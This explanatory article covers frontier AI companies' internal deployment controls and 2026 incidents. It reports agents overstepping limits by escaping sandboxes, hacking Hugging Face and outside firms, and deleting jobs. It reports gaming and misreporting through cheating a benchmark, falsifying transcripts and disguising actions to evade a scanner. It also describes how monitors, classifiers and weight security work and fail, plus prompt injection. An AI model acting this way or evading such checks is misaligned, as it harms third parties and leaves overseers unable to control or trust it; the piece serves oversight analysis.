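Other companies may do less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about internal deployment. One company said it had no formal risk management requirements for it, and another said it required the same effort for internal as for external use. OpenAI said that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development and that no model had yet reached that level, so its answers predate the controls for Astra.

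The institute also asked whether outside evaluators had finished their safety tests before broad internal deployment. One company said they had, and another said they finished afterwards. A third said they had finished only the tests for hacking, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (such as a model knowing when it is being tested) before deployment.

### The first users and the access list

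Anthropic and OpenAI then begin with a limited internal rollout. Anthropic first used Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. OpenAI restricted Astra at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. If a model does something that no test predicted, a limited rollout reduces the damage it can do and makes the cause easier to find. Extra caution makes sense for coding agents because they run commands, while a chatbot mostly produces text that a person can ignore.

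Internal users also test the safeguards. OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the protections it launched for customers. One of these is a monitor, modelled on the internal one, that looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all customer work with Astra that involves tools.

After the first rollout, an access list determines who can use which model and with what permissions. Somebody could steal or abuse any account on the list, so companies have reason to keep it short. OpenAI tightened access to Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of anyone exempted from the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

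Helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, need the strictest access lists. Two of the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute said staff must apply with a legitimate research need and get access only for a limited time. Without the time limit, people who move to other projects can keep permissions they no longer use, and anyone who takes over their accounts gets those permissions too. Anthropic's February report assessed the alignment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals separately from the ordinary model. That is a reasonable precaution, since training that removes refusals could change other behaviour.

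One of those two companies also applied safeguards against misuse while staff used its models. The other logged everything staff sent and received and kept the logs for at least 30 days. A third company said it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use, which gives an outsider almost nothing to check. The institute had also offered two stronger options: analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity, and monitoring outputs live so that suspicious ones could be changed. No answer included either, so OpenAI's later monitoring of Astra is a considerable change.

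### Why staff work with fewer safeguards than the public

Some research is impossible with the safeguards on. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, researchers have to see its best attempt, which they can't do if it refuses. People who build classifiers need examples of the answers those classifiers should block. Anthropic could measure how much Fable 5's safeguards reduced its hacking ability only because it had also tested the same weights with the safeguards off. Safeguards also slow ordinary engineers by mistakenly blocking harmless requests, and a company has less reason to accept those delays for its own employees.

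The other reason is that a company has grounds to trust its employees. It has interviewed them, knows who they are, controls the computers they work on, and can dismiss or sue them. When an employee of an AI company asks a model about a pathogen, the question is most likely part of their job.

That reasoning works best when "internal" means a few hundred people whom the company hired itself, but the word can cover many more. About 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models worked for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, because their traffic was labeled as internal use. Only the firms that supplied these contractors had vetted them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a cybersecurity blog.

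Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would misuse an unguarded model. If 200 researchers have access, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them would misuse it. Among 50,000 contractors, the expected number is five. The company would need to vet contractors more carefully than researchers to get the same level of safety, but it usually knows less about them.

Automated agents further weaken the case for trusting internal users. According to the August report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. An agent often works with permissions an employee has given it, and it may be able to start other agents. But the reasons for trusting the employee don't apply to the agent, which has no job or reputation to lose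 and isn't covered by a background check. All copies of an agent also share the same flaws.

In its February report, Anthropic said it would consider it very unlikely that a model could do serious damage from inside the company if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were always closely involved in checking it. It would consider such damage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as a senior employee gets, depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Anthropic was already somewhere between these two cases in February, because Opus 4.6 was doing some of its work there without a human operator, though the company did not regard it as fully reliable. Anthropic's models have become considerably more capable since.

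An outsider can also gain an insider's permissions through an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. If the agent is exempt from the biology classifiers, the attacker benefits from the exemption. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One reason it gives is that anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could more easily and profitably use the same technique on ordinary agents to get free computing, and nobody is known to have done this on a large scale.

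This is decent evidence about criminals who want money. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only a few hijacked sessions, though Anthropic thinks an attacker would need weeks of repeated use to get real help with a weapon.

### Logs, monitors and human reviewers

A log records what people and agents asked a model to do and what it did. It lets a company investigate problems that nobody had thought of when the model was running, though it doesn't prevent them by itself. After Anthropic learned that its models had reached the open internet during some security tests, it searched about 481 million stored transcripts for other cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified four such tests, all built by the same outside partner. The search was possible only because the transcripts had been kept. If a company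 deletes its logs after 30 days, it can search only the past month.

Monitoring means checking the records routinely instead of waiting for a reason. At Anthropic, other Claude models do the first reading. They look for these kinds of behaviour:

- deceiving the user, or seriously violating what the user wanted
- deliberately sabotaging the task
- weakening Anthropic's security, or harming the alignment of future models
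- trying to make itself or other agents harder to observe

The monitors also look for anything that could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has described in advance. The LessWrong post groups these into four pairs. A model might undermine safety research by holding back effort or by active sabotage. It might plant something in code or training data for a later misaligned model to use. It might escape control by copying its weights to outside computers or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. Or it might cause harm at another AI developer or in a government.

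A second automated stage cuts the number of common false alarms about 185-fold and summarises what remains. Specialists then read about 50 trajectories (full records of a model's work on a task) a week, decide what the flagged behaviour means, and escalate the worrying cases. The automated stages make it practical for a small team to oversee a whole company's agents.

OpenAI's monitors for Astra read whole trajectories, including the model's written reasoning, and page staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also uses past internal work for testing. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra was flagged roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

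Anthropic's main monitoring system checks work after the model has done it. The company defends relying on this by arguing that a model trying to do serious harm would probably need many attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one, after which Anthropic could put things right. The argument depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the chances were independent, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty.

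The last step works only for harm the company can undo. Engineers can remove sabotaged code once they find it, but they cannot recall weights that have been copied outside the company. Anthropic therefore also uses controls that act before harm occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed changes to the company's code, and classifiers can block some of an agent's actions. Preventing irreversible harm depends even more on isolating test environments and securing the weights.

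### Isolated test environments

To measure how well a model hacks, a company has to let it attack practice targets inside a sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their sandboxes this summer after models got out of their test environments. OpenAI used its two-week pause in training to add stronger isolation and network controls, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic suspended outside security tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the classifier that Anthropic added before restarting. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product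 engineers to security work.

In October Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new detection and blocking tools stopped every known case when Anthropic tried them. This is encouraging, but engineers who already know the cases can build tools to fit them, much as developers can prepare for published jailbreaks. Cutting off the internet is more dependable, but it makes some tests less realistic, since a model that researches a question on a saved copy of the web may behave differently on the real one.

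### Protecting the weights

None of these controls affects a thief who has copied the weights, and a thief gains more from stealing an internal model than a released one. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5, so stealing its weights would mainly free the thief from its safeguards and from Anthropic's control. A thief who stole Model 2 would get a model that nobody outside Anthropic can otherwise use.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is meant to withstand stronger attackers than the level below.

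| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
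| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic measures its security against its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to the cybersecurity blog's analysis, the standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as governments that can combine several previously unknown flaws into one attack. Its coverage is roughly that of RAND's level 3 without the most capable insiders. Anthropic says no frontier AI developer can currently stop the attackers the standard excludes.

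Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights. Several make stolen passwords less useful. Staff need a physical security key and an approved device, people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the network rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Other controls limit what an intruder can do once inside by dividing the network into separate parts, restricting where people can store files, and allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also monitors centrally for unusual activity. Two people must approve access to the weights, so a dishonest employee can't get it alone.

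Limiting how fast data can leave the network slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but suppose one fills two terabytes. At ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy it out in under half an hour. At ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. The limit does little against someone who can carry out a disk or change the limit.

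Skilled insiders are hard to stop because the people who maintain these controls know how they work and may be able to alter them. A state can also recruit such a person, or spend years looking for flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public report, so outsiders can't judge how well the whole set works.

OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, so a stolen file is useless without the key. Encryption mainly protects stored copies, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The machines running it still need other protection.

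Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its policy recommends RAND's security level 4 and controls on even the chief executive. Zvi complains that Anthropic still applies only ASL-3 protections to Model 2, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad. Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects by the time its models could automate AI research. By then, it also wants to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats from employees and models.

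Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent in the meantime. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which creates more places to attack, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. Anthropic's own safeguards also make stealing the weights more attractive, as they make it harder to get unguarded answers through an ordinary account or to train a rival model on Claude's outputs.

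Acharya and Delaney also think the industry's current security is probably not good enough against states. They suggest that AI companies learn from the strict practices of nuclear and biological research, and that the US government provide intelligence support. A company needs this support against foreign intelligence agencies because it has no intelligence service of its own to warn it of an attack.

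## How have people got past these access controls?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose August 2026 Risk Report described two failures, neither of which required a jailbreak. In the first, a misapplied setting exempted about 50,000 contractors from the biology classifiers for eleven months. In the second, a few contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission while the company was restricting it to vetted partners.

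### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic finds these people through outside vendors, which also vet them. Some contractors only rate a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority of Anthropic's could hold open-ended conversations with a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

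In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic presented the classifiers at the time as one of several safeguards, which also included offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms the contractors used. People produced about 133 million exchanges on those platforms between the two dates.

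The cause was a setting that marked traffic as internal, and it applied to the contractors' platforms. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged. If a contractor asked for help with a weapon, the model might still refuse because of its training. If it answered, no classifier would block the answer and no reviewer would get an alert. The transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to read them.

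The vendors were a weak second barrier. Anthropic admits that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers its policy considers, who have basic technical training and want a known weapon. It adds in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

The mistake itself bothers Zvi less than how long it lasted and how many people it covered. If somebody told him they had got past the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Red-teaming and bug bounties are poor at finding this kind of gap, because participants usually attack a classifier that is running.

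### Searching the old transcripts

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 were not attributed to it.

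Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations contained material that could be used for harm or for harmless purposes.

This is decent evidence that contractors weren't casually asking for weapons, but weaker evidence about anyone who was being careful. Staff read the 62 and learned how many of those alarms were false, but not how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 had missed. To estimate that, they would have to read a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

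The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger problem. Red-teamers ask for forbidden things as part of their job, so transcripts from an attacker who got hired as one would have looked like ordinary work. If five of the 378 transcripts came from such an attacker, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, there is about a 66% chance that the sample included none of the five. Even if staff did read one, they could not tell from the text what the attacker planned to do with the answer.

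Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, because the conversations were mostly short and it believes serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the contractors had access for months, so somebody could have spread one project over many short conversations. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, or eight a day, and some people presumably did far more. Checking each contractor's whole history would therefore be a better test than checking transcripts separately.

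### Why did Anthropic correct its February rating?

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. The company now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses* (2026) gives the new wording as low but not negligible.

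Anthropic raised the risk rating even though the gap probably did no harm. The February rating had assumed that the safeguards were running wherever Anthropic thought they were, and for eleven months one of the most important ones wasn't. Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which Zvi thinks is the right thing to worry about.

Anthropic had given a milder warning in April, when it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. By July its staff were making heavy use of Model 2, a more capable model.

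### The contractors' key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. The flaw gave them a key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and they used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, while the biology classifiers were not blocking anything.

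Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or get into the company's core networks. Their requests went through the vendor's environment rather than the programming interface that customers use.

The ninety-minute response was fast, but the route had been open for weeks, and nobody at Anthropic knew until an outsider pointed it out.

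The contractors could also have kept the answers they had received. Logs existed in this case, and Anthropic reviewed them and judged the risk low. Zvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons and worries more about distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the other model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. Reaching that number in two weeks would mean collecting about 700 transcripts a day, which would be easy for a program but very laborious by hand.

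### Was this the leak reported in April?

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum for collecting information about unreleased models got access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Forum members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

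One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, writes that the group also relied on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

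This is probably the event in the August report. Both accounts involve a vendor's environment and at least one contractor, and 7 to 21 April is two weeks. A journalist's request for comment would count as an outside tip. But the August report describes several contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key, whereas the press described one contractor's credentials and a group of forum members. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, which fits Anthropic's 90 minutes only if the company learned of the problem around the time of the story. The Next Web covered the April leak and later the August report without connecting them. If they were separate events, Anthropic lost control of the same restricted model twice in about a month.

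The leak reportedly happened through a contractor for Anthropic, so better vetting of the partner companies in Project Glasswing would not have prevented it. Access at the partner companies is still a fair worry. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

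Lindner also concluded that if people on a random forum could get in, China must already have done so. A capable state could presumably do what a few hobbyists did, but he offered no direct evidence that any state had.

### Insiders and leaks at other companies

The Next Web observes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so having few reported cases from other developers is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Anthropic says it reported its failures partly to get other developers to look for the same gaps.

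The best-known cases at other companies mostly involve stolen files or secrets. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A year later, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. Both companies had chosen who could have the model, but because they had handed over the file itself, they could not regain control by cancelling a key, as Anthropic can.

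Other thieves took knowledge about how to build models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. Ding had legitimate access to the company's network, so checking his identity would not have stopped him.

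The closest case to insider misuse of a model itself happened at xAI in May 2025, when somebody changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process. Grok was public, so the effect was obvious within hours. A similar change to an internal model could go unnoticed for longer, because far fewer people would see its answers.

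Attackers also steal access from customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has seen attackers use a compromised account or key to attack the customer it belonged to, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

### Who counts as internal, and for how long?

A system that sorts traffic only into internal and public has to put contractors in one of those groups. Anthropic's contractors worked for other firms and had not been through Anthropic's own vetting, but the system treated them like staff because their work fed into its training. If exemptions from the classifiers had required a stated research need, as access to some developers' helpful-only models does, someone would have had to justify giving 50,000 contractors unblocked answers about pathogens, which most of them probably didn't need.

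Exceptions also tend to remain after people have forgotten why they made them. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody involved seems to have intended harm, and Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. But it can't confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee nor the new agents, and staff found out from the damage. An expiry date on the exception would have required someone to review those instructions.

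Missing records are hard to notice because a log is also empty when nobody misuses the model. But an empty log on the contractors' platforms should have looked suspicious, because red-teamers there were deliberately asking for forbidden things. Sonnet 5 later found hundreds of their transcripts. A company can estimate how many alerts each route into a model should produce and investigate any route that produces none. It can also regularly send a harmless test request that the classifier should block, then check that the request was blocked and triggered an alert.

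Anthropic has since closed some of these gaps. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that offline monitoring had expanded to most other forms of internal agent use. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though these may not stop an employee who does so on purpose. Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that there were simple ways to turn off its monitoring system, and it left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search results and training data.

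## What if the harm comes from the model and not from its user?

An access list determines who may give a model instructions, but it does not limit what the model does next. An agent that can run programs and reach a network can damage computers belonging to people who have never used it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that models being tested had acted against outside companies or people. Staff or approved testers had started those runs for legitimate reasons, so even a perfect access list would not have prevented them.

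The risk also depends on how many agents are running, and a single approved researcher can start thousands, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol also took part.

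OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. From 8 July, many of them got around both restrictions and left one another messages on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and company credentials. Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

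The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had quickly worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

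Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI had approved the people who started the tests, but this agent acted on another agent's permission.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They had the service rebuilt, which erased an earlier message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitors covered most internal coding agents but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

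After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The attacking agents had no guardrails restricting them, but Fortune (2026) reported that guardrails hindered Hugging Face when it tried to use an AI lab's model in its defence, so it turned to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They obtained more than a thousand transcripts during six days at OpenAI, but the earlier training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside their scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts to hide their actions from the scorer. This is a problem for any company that relies on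 transcripts to find out what its agents did.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the tests involved. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

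- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into another organisation's systems and read one person's personal information.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and probably deleted a user's record.
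- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

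None of the organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the attacks. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and even the July review missed it. OpenAI later reported that misconfigured tests at Irregular had also let OpenAI's models reach the public internet.

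Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as well as the security tests. It also asked outside testers to tell models explicitly what is off limits, monitor tests live, and confirm that each task has a solution. An agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way to succeed outside the exercise.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes its models' behaviour to recklessness and to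 biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The replays also weakened the most encouraging finding from July, that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped by itself. When researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran hacking exercises 122 times on seven models, with the developers' hacking classifiers turned off. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

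Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of Sol's 35. These are not reliable failure rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. The institute now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is adding live monitoring.

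The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Were these models public?

| Model | Incident | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Hugging Face | Never intended for release |
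| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face; AISI | General release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Anthropic | Unreleased version of a model now on general release |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | General release by the time of the disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic; AISI | Restricted access; the public Fable 5 has the same weights |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Anthropic | Never intended for release |

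Two of the six models were never meant for customers but still attacked outside companies. The other four were not running in the form the public gets. The Anthropic incidents happened during the company's regular pre-release tests, and in all the incidents the testers had removed or reduced the safeguards against hacking.

The safeguards applied to customers would probably have helped. Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that its research models attacked surrounding infrastructure over 100 times less often in a later test when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software around it. Both companies were testing against incidents they already understood, which made it easier to succeed. But the results are plausible, since a filter that stops a customer from hacking a company can also stop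 an agent that starts doing so on its own. The public version of a model may therefore be safer to run than the internal one, at least when the harm is hacking, though a hacking classifier would do less to stop an agent that quietly falsified its employer's research.

Better isolation would also have helped, particularly at Anthropic, where the internet connection was open by mistake. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The other remedy is to train models differently. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. None of Anthropic's released models misbehaved as badly in the same simulations. This supports the view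 that models learn some of this recklessness when training rewards success however they achieve it, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The best evidence that internal use can reveal problems with a model's own behavior comes from a model OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. By May 2026 it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of staff began using the model under monitoring, it did things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

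In one case, an internal OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but under the contest rules, entries go on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when their sandbox blocked them from posting there. This one spent an hour finding a way out and posted its entry, making OpenAI's research public. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The post also helped a competitor's model, since one of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

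In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and said in its comments that it did so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It rated everything they missed as low severity, although one of those cases was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, and had seen no serious circumvention in that time.

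This supports internal use as a stage of testing. The failures appeared because the model had hours to keep trying on real work, conditions that the existing tests did not reproduce. If OpenAI had released the model to the public straight after those tests, the same failures could have appeared on thousands of customers' computers.

But the contest entry reached the public before anyone at OpenAI stopped it, so using the model only internally did not keep the consequences inside the company. OpenAI also failed to extend monitoring to all of its internal use. Its account implies that the new monitor already covered staff sessions when agents in an unmonitored test broke into Hugging Face. Fortune reported that the long-running model was also the unreleased model in that attack, though OpenAI does not make that connection in its accounts of the two episodes. If Fortune is right, OpenAI was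 monitoring the model during everyday work but not while testing its ability to hack.

Internal use is a useful test if a company treats it as a real deployment, with few users at first, live monitoring and a way to stop the deployment. But it is unsuitable for a model that has failed its tests, because employees will give the model real tools and work.

### What can a simulated attack show?

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would repeat the July behaviour. It planted off-limits targets around each task and recorded whether the model went after them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

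The gap is too large to dismiss, but a score of zero does not mean the behaviour never happens. A model that passes all of 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. That would be 300 failures among 10,000 agents, and OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI also designed this test after studying the incident, while it was training its models against the same behaviour, so a good score may partly reflect preparation for this one situation.

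A model may also recognise that it is being tested, avoid the trap, and then behave differently when the target is real. Astra's zero could therefore reflect good alignment, skill at recognising tests, or both. Conversely, a model that concludes that nothing around it is real may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, so Sol's 56% could be too high.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the July exercises, with 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised these rates. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. That was correct, because Anthropic had simulated everything. But Mythos 5 had also described real surroundings as fake, so researchers can't excuse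 a harmful action just because the model described the situation as a simulation.

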